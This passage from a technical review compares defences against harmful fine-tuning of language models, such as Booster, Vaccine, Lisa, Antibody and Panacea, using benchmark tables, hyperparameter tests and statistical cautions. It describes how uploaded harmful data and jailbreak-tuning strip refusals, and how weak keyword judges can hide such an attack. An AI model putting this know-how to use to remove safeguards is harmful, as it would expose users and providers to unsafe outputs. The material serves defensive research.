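They then varied α with λ at 5:

| α | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 31.8 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 72.4 | 78.0 | 75.3 |

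With λ = 100 or α ≥ 0.5, the model was far more harmful after fine-tuning than one with no defence. SST2 accuracy would not have revealed this, since it was 93.6% at λ = 100 and 92.7% at α = 0.5. Huang and colleagues think a large λ stops the model from learning the alignment data, and that a large α destabilises training and makes the simulated harmful step unlike a real one.

The damage might arise from the λ∇h(w) term in the update rule, which on its own is ordinary training on harmful answers at λ times the usual weight. Normally −λ∇h(w′) cancels most of this term, because w′ is close to w. If α is so large that the two gradients have little in common, the cancellation fails and the provider trains its model to comply with harmful requests. A provider should therefore check both the harmful score and the harmful loss of the aligned model before accepting any customers.

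Setting λ or α to zero turns Booster into SFT, so both settings should score close to the 33.7 reported for SFT in the main table. They score 27.0 and 31.8, which gives a spread of 6.7 points across three scores for what should be the same method. Differences of a few points between settings are therefore weak evidence, and the results don't show whether λ = 5 or λ = 20 is better.

The results also fit the first-order formula poorly. If the bracket equaled α‖∇h‖, only the product λα would matter. But λ = 1 with α = 0.1 (a product of 0.1) gave 26.0, while λ = 5 with α = 0.01 (a product of 0.05) gave 4.7. Noise between runs is unlikely to explain a 21-point difference. The harmful gradient may change substantially within a step of 0.1, which would make the linear estimate inaccurate.

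During training, a provider can check whether the linear approximation holds with almost no extra computation, because the program already computes both harmful losses and the gradient norm. If the measured drop in harmful loss is far from α‖∇h‖, the step is too long for the approximation. In that case, λ and α need separate tuning, though the setting isn't necessarily wrong.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity as a limitation. They found that the best settings differed between customer tasks, but a provider has to choose one pair before it knows the tasks. To keep their comparison fair, they used the same pair for every task.

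Later work has used different settings. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) ran Booster with λ = 20 and α = 0.01, the best values in the two separate tests above. Akram and colleagues combined Booster's regulariser with Vaccine's perturbation and found that λ only weakly affected how often the model kept refusing after an attack, and that a larger λ didn't consistently help.

### Matching the attack's data

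Booster needs few harmful examples. With 50, the harmful score was 5.1, close to the 4.0 with 5,000. With 20 or fewer, it was between 54.0 and 65.9, much worse than with SFT. Huang and colleagues say that so few examples can't represent the harmful perturbation. The model may also have flattened the loss on these examples by memorising their harmful answers, though this wouldn't explain why the failure disappears so suddenly at 50.

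The provider's harmful examples all resembled the attack because they came from BeaverTails, as did the customer's harmful examples and the prompts used to compute the harmful score, though each was a different sample. Huang and colleagues state in their slides that the provider's harmful data comes from the same distribution as the attacker's. They suggest public datasets as a source, but these may not match what a customer uploads.

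Booster flattens the loss only on the data it trains with, so a mismatch between the provider's harmful examples and a customer's matters. Even if the gradient of the provider's harmful loss is close to zero after alignment, a customer's harmful examples may have a large gradient in another direction and can still change the model quickly. Even within the provider's dataset, the average loss can be flat while individual losses are steep. Two examples with gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0) have an average gradient of zero, yet fine-tuning on either one alone would lower its loss rapidly. Booster's use of random batches of ten examples reduces this problem but does not remove it.

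Customers can attack a model with data other than plain harmful questions and answers. The identity attack that Leong and colleagues studied contained no explicitly harmful requests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open models and found that jailbreak-tuning usually did the most damage. This method trains the model on harmful examples with an added trigger or an altered writing style. The attackers in these tests had full access to the weights and used only harmful data, so the ranking may differ for a customer who hides a few harmful examples in a larger file.

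A provider can test how much Booster's protection depends on its harmful dataset resembling the attacker's data. BeaverTails labels harmful content by category, so the provider could leave one category, such as violence, out of the harmful dataset and then attack the model with examples from that category alone. Repeating this for several categories, and once with harmful data from an unrelated source, would show how much of the protection carries over to harmful data not used during alignment.

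### One simulated step for thousands

Booster's default attack has 2,000 fine-tuning steps, but each alignment step simulates only one. The simulated step has length α = 0.1, which is about two or three real steps if the adaptors cover two square weight matrices in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers. At rank 32, those adaptors have 16.8 million entries, and an update that moved each entry by the fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001 would have a length of about 0.04. A penalty on the slope at the starting point doesn't control how steep the loss becomes further away.

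TAR, a defence that another group released about a month before Booster, simulates several steps. In the simplified, one-step form that Huang and colleagues use for comparison, TAR minimises

r(w) − λh(w − α∇h(w)),

where r(w) is a loss that preserves the model's general abilities. There are two main differences. TAR trains on ordinary data where Booster trains on harmful prompts with safe answers, and TAR tries to keep the harmful loss high after the attack, whereas Booster only tries to limit how far it falls.

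Huang and colleagues first tried a term like TAR's, using the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss. The harmful loss grew so large that the model collapsed and repeated a single word whatever the prompt. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training can always lower this term by making harmful answers even less likely. Booster instead subtracts the loss after the step from the loss before it, and raising both by the same amount doesn't change the difference. TAR's published version uses an entropy loss, which has an upper limit.

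*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that simulating too few steps is the main reason such defences fail. It derives an upper bound on the relative error of a defender's training gradient when training simulates T_train attack steps and the real attack takes T_test:

error ≤ η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms.

Here η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Simulating more steps shrinks the second term slowly, and against a 2,000-step attack, going from one simulated step to 100 reduces it by only 5%. The first term remains even when the number of simulated steps matches the number of attack steps. The bound applies to a defender who minimises the safe loss after an attack, which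 is not Booster's objective. A loose upper bound also doesn't prove that the actual error is large.

The same paper proposes PATCHER, which saves computation by not simulating a long attack at every training step. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps, records the total change in the weights, and adds that change to the model during a series of safety-training updates. It then simulates a new attack starting from the improved model and repeats the process.

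In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on harmful data. After an attack with BeaverTails data, the model protected by Booster complied with 57.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, compared with 56.0% for SFT and 18.2% for PATCHER. Across three attack datasets and three test sets, Booster's compliance rate was always within 8 percentage points of SFT's, and it was worse in six of the nine comparisons.

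These results count against Booster in a setting that Huang and colleagues didn't design it for. A provider that fine-tunes with LoRA and sets the learning rate itself never gives the customer this much control. The results also don't isolate the effect of the number of simulated steps, because PATCHER and Booster have different objectives. TAR simulates several steps and did worst in that test, with 91.2%, so more steps alone don't guarantee a better defence.

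Independent tests also suggest that Booster's protection is limited. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), Booster's harmful score rose from 1.43 after the shortest attack to 51.93 after the longest. Hossain and colleagues, whose toolkit includes a new implementation of Booster, conclude that current alignment-stage defences largely fail when the attacker can search over training settings.

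Huang and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They concede that the harmful score rises with the share of harmful data and call this a common weakness of alignment-stage defences. They also accept that these defences face unpredictable attacks, but argue that research on the defences should continue.

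## Combining defences

Combining defences has helped most when they act at different stages. Adding Vaccine's embedding shift to Booster, which also acts during alignment, lowered the average harmful score by about four points. Adding a defence during the customer's fine-tuning lowered the score to about 2 in one set of tests, close to the score after fine-tuning on clean data. However, this later defence adds computation to every fine-tuning job and often reduces accuracy somewhat on the customer's task.

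### Vaccine and Booster in one alignment run

Vaccine changes the alignment loss and Booster adds a separate term for harmful data, so the two can be combined in one objective. Huang and colleagues do this by replacing the alignment loss f(w) in Booster's objective with Vaccine's loss under the worst shift. The harmful term doesn't depend on that shift, so the worst shift is the same as in Vaccine alone. Each training step needs four passes, two on alignment data and two on harmful data. Booster's three passes took 1.86 hours, so four should take about 2.5 hours, compared with 0.54 hours for SFT.

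Huang and colleagues tested the combination with only 500 alignment examples, a tenth of their usual number. The table gives harmful scores on SST2 as the customer uploads more data, a tenth of which is harmful.

| Uploaded examples | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 27.7 | 60.2 | 72.2 | 74.8 | 75.7 | 62.1 |
| Booster | 12.2 | 26.6 | 47.5 | 67.3 | 71.8 | 45.1 |
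| Vaccine and Booster | 6.0 | 23.8 | 44.4 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 41.2 |

The combination beat Booster at all five sizes, by 2.8 to 6.2 points, and average accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.4%. The five wins are weaker evidence than five independent ones, because the attacks on each method presumably started from the same aligned model. One lucky alignment run would then improve all five scores.

Adding alignment data helped far more than adding Vaccine did. With 5,000 alignment examples, Booster alone averaged 23.3 over the same five attack sizes, almost 22 points lower than with 500. A provider that is short of alignment data should therefore collect more before adding Vaccine. The published comparison covers only the smaller dataset, so it is unclear whether Vaccine would still help a Booster model trained on 5,000 examples.

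### VaccineBooster

Akram and colleagues later proposed a similar combination called VaccineBooster. They treat it as an open question whether the two mechanisms complement each other, although the Booster paper had already tested this. Each training step first computes Booster's two harmful gradients, using the same simulated step of 0.1, and restores the original weights. It then makes Vaccine's two passes over a batch of alignment examples, adds λ times the difference between the harmful gradients to the resulting gradient, and updates the weights.

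Because VaccineBooster scales the shift at each layer separately, the total shift over 32 layers is about 5.7 times Vaccine's at the same ρ. In the Vaccine paper's tests, large shifts reduced accuracy on the customer's task. Akram and colleagues didn't measure task accuracy, so they would have missed any such drop.

They aligned Llama2-7B on 5,000 examples for three passes, then attacked it with one pass over 500 harmful examples. Before the attack, all three models refused all ten test prompts. The table shows how often they still refused afterwards, along with a moderation score, where lower is better. OpenAI's moderation service scores each answer between 0 and 1 in several categories of harm, and the researchers averaged each answer's highest score over the ten answers.

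| Method | Refusals after attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |
| VaccineBooster, repeated | 40% | 0.329 |

Akram and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which Vaccine's shift makes answers less harmful while Booster's term preserves refusals. They present this only as a pattern, because the evidence is thin. They ran each method once without fixing the random seed, and repeating the VaccineBooster configuration raised its refusals from two to four. The difference between five refusals and two could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). The study has no undefended baseline, so it can't show that any of the three defences helped.

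Booster's term may also have been too weak to matter, which more prompts and more runs would not fix. VaccineBooster uses λ = 0.001, while Booster's default is 5. In the Booster paper, λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 gave harmful scores of about 26, almost the same as the 27.0 with the term switched off. At λ = 0.001, the difference between the two harmful gradients would have to be a thousand times as large as the safety gradient to have equal influence on an update. The training settings differ between the papers, so the useful range of λ may differ too. Still, the "Booster only" model could be close to an ordinary SFT model, and VaccineBooster close to Vaccine alone.

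The tests of λ give some support to this reading. With λ = 0.0001, VaccineBooster should be almost identical to the Vaccine-only method, yet its moderation score was 0.362, compared with 0.411 for Vaccine alone. That gap is half of VaccineBooster's lead over Vaccine in the main comparison. The largest λ tested, 0.1, gave a score of 0.283. Booster's default is fifty times larger, so a repeat of the experiment should include values near 5.

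The study also shows how a poor safety measure can hide a successful attack. Akram and colleagues computed a harm score by counting words such as "harm", "illegal" and "address". A polite refusal containing all three words scores 30 out of 100, while a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words scores zero. After the attack, VaccineBooster's keyword score improved from 24 to 20 even though it had stopped refusing most of the prompts. The researchers therefore relied on the moderation score instead. A vague or irrelevant answer can also score well on that measure, so it helps to report refusals separately.

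### Adding a defence during fine-tuning

The Vaccine paper combined its method with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older technique that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier training. The combination lowered the harmful score but also sharply reduced accuracy. EWC makes these weights harder to change whether the customer's examples are harmful or benign, so it also slows learning of the customer's task.

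Lisa, a defence that acts during the customer's fine-tuning, offers a better trade-off in some settings. It alternates between training on the provider's alignment data and on the customer's data, and penalises large moves away from the weights of the previous phase. Huang and colleagues used it on a model aligned with Booster. These results are for Llama2-7B on GSM8K with a harmful ratio of 0.1:

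| Method | Harmful score, 1,000 examples | Harmful score, 2,000 examples | Accuracy, 1,000 examples | Accuracy, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.2 | 58.6 | 16.1 | 19.3 |
| Lisa | 10.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 16.1 |
| Booster | 9.5 | 38.5 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| Booster and Lisa | 2.0 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 16.1 |

Booster's protection weakened badly when the upload doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 examples, but the protection from Booster and Lisa together did not. If each defence had cut the share of unsafe answers by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, the harmful score would have been 4.1 with 1,000 examples and 6.4 with 2,000. The combination scored lower both times, possibly because Booster slows harmful learning enough for Lisa's safety phases to undo it before it builds up.

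With 1,000 examples, adding Lisa to Booster reduced the number of correct answers by about a quarter. This loss doesn't seem inherent to the combination, since accuracy rose from 58.4% to 61.1% on Gemma2-9B and fell by less than a point on Qwen2-7B. Harmful scores on those models were already below 5 with Booster alone, and adding Lisa brought them below 2.

### Weighting the customer's examples with Antibody

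Lisa trains on harmful and benign customer examples alike. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the aligned model to identify examples that look harmful and reduces their influence. It changes both safety alignment and the customer's fine-tuning.

The alignment part builds on Booster. It penalises the same drop in harmful loss after a simulated harmful step, but adjusts λ at every training step. If a is the gradient of the alignment loss and s is the gradient of Booster's penalty, then

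λ_t = max(0, ξ − (s·a)/‖s‖²),

with ξ = 5. When the two gradients are unrelated, their dot product is zero and λ_t equals 5, Booster's default. If the alignment update already flattens the harmful loss, λ_t falls, and if it makes the loss steeper, λ_t rises.

Unlike Booster, Antibody also has a term that trains the model to keep refusing after the simulated step. Antibody moves the weights towards harmful answers, measures the loss on generic refusals such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and uses the resulting gradient in the update to the original weights.

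During the customer's fine-tuning, the program computes a score for each example i in a batch:

r_i = log[P(customer's answer | prompt) / P(generic refusal | prompt)].

It then gives the example the weight e^(r_i) divided by the sum of e^(r_j) over the batch, where r_i is the example's score. After a harmful prompt, an aligned model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to the harmful answer, so a harmful example gets a low weight. Suppose a batch has two benign examples with scores of 2 and a harmful one with a score of −1. Their weights are about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, whereas ordinary training would give each a weight of one third. As the model learns the benign task, the benign scores rise and the harmful example's weight falls further.

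The published formula does not correct for answer length. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so if each token has a probability of 0.8, a 10-token answer has a log probability of about −2 and a 100-token answer about −22. If a refusal is equally likely after both prompts, the shorter answer gets almost all the weight. A provider should check for this effect before using the method on conversational data, where answers vary widely in length.

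Nguyen and colleagues compared the defences on Llama2-7B with a harmful ratio of 0.2. They averaged three runs per result, except on AlpacaEval, where they ran each method once. They also rebuilt the datasets after finding that earlier versions used in this field shared examples between alignment, attack and evaluation. Such overlap could make a defence look better than it is, because the model may already have seen the test prompts with safe answers. These are the harmful scores:

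| Method | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 | 39.5 |
| Vaccine | 44.2 | 39.7 | 23.6 | 55.9 |
| Booster | 14.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 36.9 |
| Lisa | 22.9 | 20.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Booster and Lisa | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | not reported |
| Antibody | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 24.2 |

On the first three tasks, Antibody was only slightly safer than Booster with Lisa. Its clearer advantage was accuracy, which was higher by 1.4 points on SST2, 3.8 on AGNEWS and 2.8 on GSM8K. The safety ranking also depends on the model. On Gemma2-9B with SST2, Antibody had a harmful score of 11.3, compared with 4.1 for Booster with Lisa.

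The results differ on AlpacaEval, which is more chat-like. Lisa alone had less than half of Antibody's harmful score, with about the same accuracy. Booster was more accurate than either (65.2%, compared with 58.1% for Antibody), but its harmful score was barely below SFT's. A provider of chat assistants therefore has more reason to try Lisa than Antibody, ideally on a model aligned with Booster, although that combination still needs testing on this kind of data.

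In an ablation on GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues added Antibody's parts one at a time. SFT had a harmful score of 23.9. The adaptive alignment penalty lowered it to 13.0, weighting the customer's examples lowered it further to 4.4, and adding the refusal term during alignment brought it to 1.2. Booster, with its constant λ, scored 9.1 in the same setting, so the adaptive λ showed no advantage on its own. Antibody's lead over Booster seems to come from the weights and the refusal term. Because the parts were added in a fixed order, we can't tell from the ablation how well the weights would work on a model with ordinary safety alignment.

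Antibody needed less alignment data than Booster. With 1,000 examples, its average harmful score over SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K was 6.4, while Booster's was 39.3. It also resisted longer attacks better, and its harmful score stayed below 10 when the customer's fine-tuning increased from 10 passes to 100. Raising the learning rate had little effect until the rate reached 0.0001, ten times the default.

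Antibody's weighting depends on the aligned model assigning a higher probability to a refusal than to the customer's harmful answer. Under Leong and colleagues' identity attack, the model would probably not do so, and Antibody might give those examples normal weights. The tests with BeaverTails data don't cover this kind of attack.

Antibody's alignment took 5.81 hours, compared with 5.09 for Booster and 1.00 for SFT. Each customer job then took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. After about 24 jobs, the added time across jobs exceeds the extra time Antibody spent on alignment relative to SFT. A provider with thousands of customers therefore loses much of the time saving that made alignment-stage defences attractive.

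### Repairing the weights afterwards with Panacea

A provider can also wait until fine-tuning has finished and then shift the weights to restore refusals. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, first tried random noise. Enough noise made a fine-tuned model less harmful, but the largest amount reduced its accuracy on the customer's task to 0.7%. Adding random noise to embeddings had caused the same problem in the Vaccine paper.

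Panacea uses the harmful gradient to choose a direction instead. Let h(w) again be the loss on the provider's harmful dataset. The final shift to the weights is

v = ρ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖,

which is the shift of length ρ that raises the harmful loss most, to first order. Booster simulates a step in the opposite direction, towards harmful answers, whereas Panacea takes a real step away from them.

Panacea also changes the customer's fine-tuning. If g(w) is the loss on the customer's data, each update is

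w + η{λ[∇h(w + v) − ∇h(w)] − ∇g(w)}.

The bracketed part steers the model towards weights where the final shift will raise the harmful loss more. The program recomputes v at every step and adds the last v to the finished weights. It needs three gradients per step instead of one, so each customer's job should take roughly three times as long.

Wang and colleagues tested Panacea after ordinary SFT alignment, with a harmful ratio of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00002, twice the rate in the Booster experiments. These are the harmful scores on Llama2-7B, with accuracy averaged over the four tasks:

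| Method | GSM8K | SST2 | AlpacaEval | AGNEWS | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.8 | 55.5 | 23.1 | 54.3 | 59.9 |
| Vaccine | 25.4 | 53.8 | 34.7 | 54.9 | 57.3 |
| Booster | 42.3 | 49.5 | 21.9 | 46.5 | 60.3 |
| Panacea | 20.1 | 32.2 | 18.7 | 44.5 | 59.6 |

Panacea had the lowest harmful score on every task, with almost no average loss in accuracy. On AGNEWS, however, the model still gave unsafe answers to more than 40% of harmful prompts.

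Almost all of the benefit came from the final shift. On GSM8K, the harmful score was 44.3 without it and 20.1 with it. Reducing λ from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised the score only to 22.5, so a provider might get most of the protection, and avoid most of the extra computation, by fine-tuning normally and taking one step at the end. Raising λ to 0.01 lowered the harmful score to 5.3 but cut GSM8K accuracy from 16.7% to 8.7%.

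Panacea has two practical advantages over Vaccine and Booster. It works on models that someone else has already aligned. On the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-9B, it lowered the harmful score from 54.4 to 15.6 while accuracy rose from 77.0% to 80.3%. It also kept some protection when the provider's harmful data came from a different source than the attacker's. At a harmful ratio of 0.1, Panacea's harmful score in that test was 41.7, compared with 84.8 for SFT and 73.7 for Vaccine. At a ratio of 0.05, the scores were 11.7, 74.6 and 48.7, respectively.

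Wang and colleagues ran these tests on models with ordinary safety alignment, so the results support Panacea as an alternative to Vaccine or Booster but don't show what it would add to them. Panacea may work poorly with Booster because its final shift raises the harmful loss by ρ‖∇h(w)‖ to first order, and Booster trains the model to make that gradient small. If the gradient is still small after the customer's fine-tuning, the shift may do little to restore refusals.

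Vaccine may combine better with the final shift than Booster does, because it doesn't directly penalise the harmful gradient. A provider could test this by fine-tuning models aligned with SFT, Vaccine and Booster on the same harmful upload, then measuring ‖∇h(w)‖ and the harmful score before and after the shift. If Booster's flattening interferes with the shift, the Booster model's harmful score should fall least.

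## Comparing the defences on equal terms

Harmful scores are comparable only within the same experiment. Vaccine scores 48.2 in one paper and 23.8 in another, with the same model, customer task and harmful ratio. That difference is far bigger than the one either paper found between Vaccine and ordinary SFT. Few groups independent of the developers have compared Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster. In the independent comparison closest to a provider's situation, Booster clearly beat SFT, but Vaccine did not.

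### The usual rivals: RepNoise and TAR

RepNoise trains the model to turn harmful examples into embeddings that look like random noise. It does this by penalising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two sets of vectors differ. Let x and x′ be embeddings of harmful examples, let y and y′ be random draws from a Gaussian distribution, and let k be a function that is larger for more similar vectors. Then

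MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average. The first two terms measure similarity within each set, and the third measures similarity between the sets. If the embeddings have the same distribution as the noise, all three averages are equal and the penalty is zero. An attacker should then find little in the embeddings from which to rebuild harmful answers. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues object that harmful fine-tuning can still reshape this distribution under some conditions.

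TAR uses meta-learning, which trains a model according to how it will perform after further training. Ordinary meta-learning minimises the sum of f_i(w − ∇f_i(w)) over the tasks' losses f_i to find weights w that work well on many tasks after one gradient step. TAR has the opposite aim for harmful data. After each simulated attack on a copy of the model, it updates the original weights so that the model will learn less from the next attack.

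Comparisons with TAR should report how many steps it simulates, because a version that simulates fewer than the original is a weaker baseline. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* found that TAR did worse than SFT. The paper used TAR's official code and recipe for refusing harmful requests, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the result.

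### Why scores differ between papers

The next table compares the experiments in the Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster papers. All used Llama2-7B, SST2 and 1,000 customer examples. "Clean" means that none of the customer examples were harmful.

| | Vaccine experiments | T-Vaccine experiments | Booster experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, clean | 48.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Vaccine, clean | 42.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
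| SFT, p = 0.1 | 55.2 | 30.9 | 33.7 |
| Vaccine, p = 0.1 | 48.2 | 23.8 | 28.3 |
| RepNoise, p = 0.1 | – | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| TAR, p = 0.1 | – | 19.2 | – |
| T-Vaccine, p = 0.1 | – | 15.0 | – |
| Booster, p = 0.1 | – | – | 8.3 |
| Alignment examples | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Alignment passes | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Batch size | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Alignment learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

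In the Vaccine experiments, the Vaccine model scored 43.8 after safety alignment, before it had seen any customer data, so the attack does not explain the high scores. The difference probably comes from the alignment itself, because all three teams used the same moderation model to label answers.

The alignment dataset is the most likely cause of the difference in clean scores. The Vaccine experiments used the safe answers in BeaverTails, while the later experiments used an enriched version of that dataset. The T-Vaccine and Booster experiments differ in the number of examples, the LoRA rank and the learning rate, yet their clean scores are all close to 1. However, the Vaccine experiments also used smaller batches and more passes over the data, and 50 passes might make a model memorise its examples instead of learning to refuse new prompts. Two more alignment runs would distinguish between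 these explanations, one with the enriched data and the original schedule, the other with the original data and the newer schedule.

The amount of alignment data matters. In the Booster experiments, Vaccine scored 28.3 with 5,000 alignment examples and 60.2 with 500, against the same attack.

At p = 0.1, Vaccine leads SFT by 7.0, 7.2 and 5.4 points in the three papers. Most of the lead in the Vaccine experiments was already there on clean data, but Vaccine had no lead on clean data in the other two papers. Similar leads can therefore reflect different effects, and the clean scores are needed to tell them apart.

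Batch size also changes the strength of the attack. Twenty passes over 1,000 examples take 2,000 weight updates in batches of 10, but only 1,260 in batches of 16. With AdamW, the optimiser in all these experiments, update size depends mainly on the learning rate, so fewer updates usually move the weights less. This may partly explain why SFT scored 61.7 on SST2 at p = 0.2 in the Booster experiments but only 36.3 in those of Nguyen and colleagues, who used batches of 16. They also used different test prompts and rebuilt the datasets.

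The table's scores for Booster (8.3) and T-Vaccine (15.0) come from separate experiments, so they don't show which defence is safer. It is somewhat better to compare each with Vaccine in its own experiment, where T-Vaccine's score was 37% lower than Vaccine's and Booster's was 71% lower. This favours Booster, but Booster trained on 5,000 harmful examples, while T-Vaccine used 200, and only to choose layers. A provider deciding between them should test both on the same data.

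### How large a gap has to be

A harmful score near 50 on 500 prompts has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.24 percentage points. If a second model has a similar score and the two sampling errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2.24² + 2.24²), or about 3.2 points. Two equally safe models would therefore differ by more than about 6.2 points in only about 5% of comparisons.

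In Vaccine's SST2 experiments, its lead over SFT was 9.8 points at p = 0.05, 7.0 at p = 0.1 and 3.4 at p = 0.2. The 9.8-point lead is about three standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. The 7.0-point lead only just passes the threshold for statistical significance. A gap of 3.4 points or more would occur by chance in about 28% of comparisons between equally safe models.

The same calculation weakens several other rankings at p = 0.1. RepNoise led SFT by 4.4 points in the T-Vaccine experiments and 1.6 in the Booster experiments, both less than two standard errors. T-Vaccine's 4.2-point lead over TAR is about 1.8 standard errors. Booster's 20-point lead over Vaccine, however, is about 12 standard errors.

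#### Testing the same prompts in pairs

These calculations treat the two models' results as independent, although both models usually answer the same prompts. Some prompts get unsafe answers from almost any model, and others from almost none. A paired test removes this shared variation by using only the prompts on which the models differ.

Let b be the number of prompts that only the SFT model answered unsafely, and c the number that only the Vaccine model did. With n prompts, the difference in harmful score is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

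√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

A 3.4-point lead on 500 prompts means that b − c = 17. If the models differ on 61 prompts, with b = 39 and c = 22, the standard error is 1.6 points and the lead is about 2.2 standard errors. If they differ on 201 prompts, with b = 109 and c = 92, the standard error is 2.8 points and the lead could easily be due to chance. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses b and c. Published totals don't give these counts, so researchers should save the judgement on every answer.

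#### Repeating the training

A paired test can show that two particular models differ, but not that the methods would differ again in new training runs. In the Booster experiments, the default method scored 8.3 in the main comparison and 4.0 in the test of harmful dataset size, apparently with the same settings. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error is probably too small to explain this difference, even if the two tests used different prompts.

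The three SFT-equivalent runs in the Booster paper scored 27.0, 31.8 and 33.7, a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the Vaccine experiments varied as much, the difference between two single runs on 500 prompts would have a standard error of √(3.2² + 2 × 3.5²) ≈ 5.9 points. Even the 9.8-point lead would then be only 1.7 standard errors. This calculation is a rough guide, because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

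On these assumptions, adding training runs would reduce the standard error more than adding prompts. Doubling the prompts to 1,000 would lower it from 5.9 to about 5.4 points, while training each method three times would lower it to about 4.3. Each repeat should include safety alignment as well as the attack, because alignment can also vary from run to run.

### How the judge can reverse a ranking

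Harmful scores depend on a moderation model, but researchers also judge answers in other ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". A grader such as StrongREJECT gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, based on whether it complies with the request and how specific and convincing it is.

A keyword list and a moderation model can give different safety rankings. Suppose two models are each given 100 harmful prompts. Model A refuses 60 and gives 40 unsafe answers. Model B refuses 30, gives harmless but irrelevant answers to 50, and gives 20 unsafe answers. Model A scores better on the keyword list, and model B scores better on the moderation model. Akram and colleagues found such a split, with Booster refusing most often and VaccineBooster getting the best moderation score. Li and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure, because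 keyword matching can detect a refusal but not whether the rest of the answer is safe.

A safe-or-unsafe label also doesn't measure how harmful an answer is. When Liu and colleagues asked several models for the best way to kill an enemy, the RepNoise model mostly advised avoiding a fight, while the Vaccine model listed weapons and methods. The moderation model labelled both answers unsafe, so they count equally towards the harmful score. A grader that considers specificity would probably score them differently.

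Hossain and colleagues report that StrongREJECT has state-of-the-art agreement with human ratings. They also compared it with three other safety tests on models that attackers had altered, and found that increases in the scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.71. With correlations of this size, the tests will probably all show a large loss of safety but may rank two similar defences differently.

The threshold on a graded scale matters too. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* counted an attack as successful only if the judge scored the answer 5, then repeated the analysis with a threshold of 4. The success rate against PATCHER, the paper's own defence, rose but stayed well below the rates for the other methods on all three test sets. This makes it less likely that the choice of threshold produced the paper's ranking.

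A model can also get a high score by complying with harmful requests even if it can no longer give useful answers. Hossain and colleagues therefore select only attacks that lower a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%. Without this limit, some models seemed dangerous even though they had lost much of their general ability.

### What independent comparisons found

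The Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster papers share an author, Tiansheng Huang, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Nguyen and colleagues are a separate group, but they were promoting their own defence, Antibody, so they had a reason to want the older methods to do badly. They had no obvious reason to favour Booster over Vaccine.

Their comparison also has a better design than the earlier ones, with rebuilt datasets, 699 test prompts and three runs behind most results. The following harmful scores are for models fine-tuned on GSM8K at p = 0.2:

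| Method | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.9 | 14.5 | 32.1 |
| Vaccine | 23.6 | 18.2 | 38.2 |
| Booster | 9.1 | 2.2 | 22.1 |

Booster had the lowest harmful score and the highest accuracy of these methods on every model. Vaccine matched SFT on Llama2-7B and did worse on the other two models, although the gap on Qwen2-7B could be due to chance. In the earlier table of Antibody's results, Vaccine also did worse than SFT on SST2, AGNEWS and AlpacaEval with Llama2-7B.

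At p = 0.1 on GSM8K with Llama2-7B, Nguyen and colleagues found scores of 15.6 for SFT, 13.1 for Vaccine and 2.9 for Booster (lower is better). In the Booster paper's main table, Vaccine beat Booster on GSM8K by 2.7 points, 3.7 to 6.4. In its appendix, Booster led at p = 0.1, but by only one point. On this task, Booster therefore looks better in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison than in its own paper.

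It is unclear why Vaccine did so badly. A perturbation intensity too low for the new setup would make Vaccine behave like SFT, but would not make it worse than SFT. Larger batches and lower learning rates can stop Vaccine from learning its alignment data, and Nguyen and colleagues used both. But their Vaccine model scored only 1.3 after clean GSM8K fine-tuning, compared with 2.1 for SFT, so its safety alignment seems to have worked. Until someone explains the result, a provider shouldn't assume that Vaccine will outperform SFT in a new setup.

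*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* is not a fully separate check on these findings, because three of its four authors also worked on Antibody.

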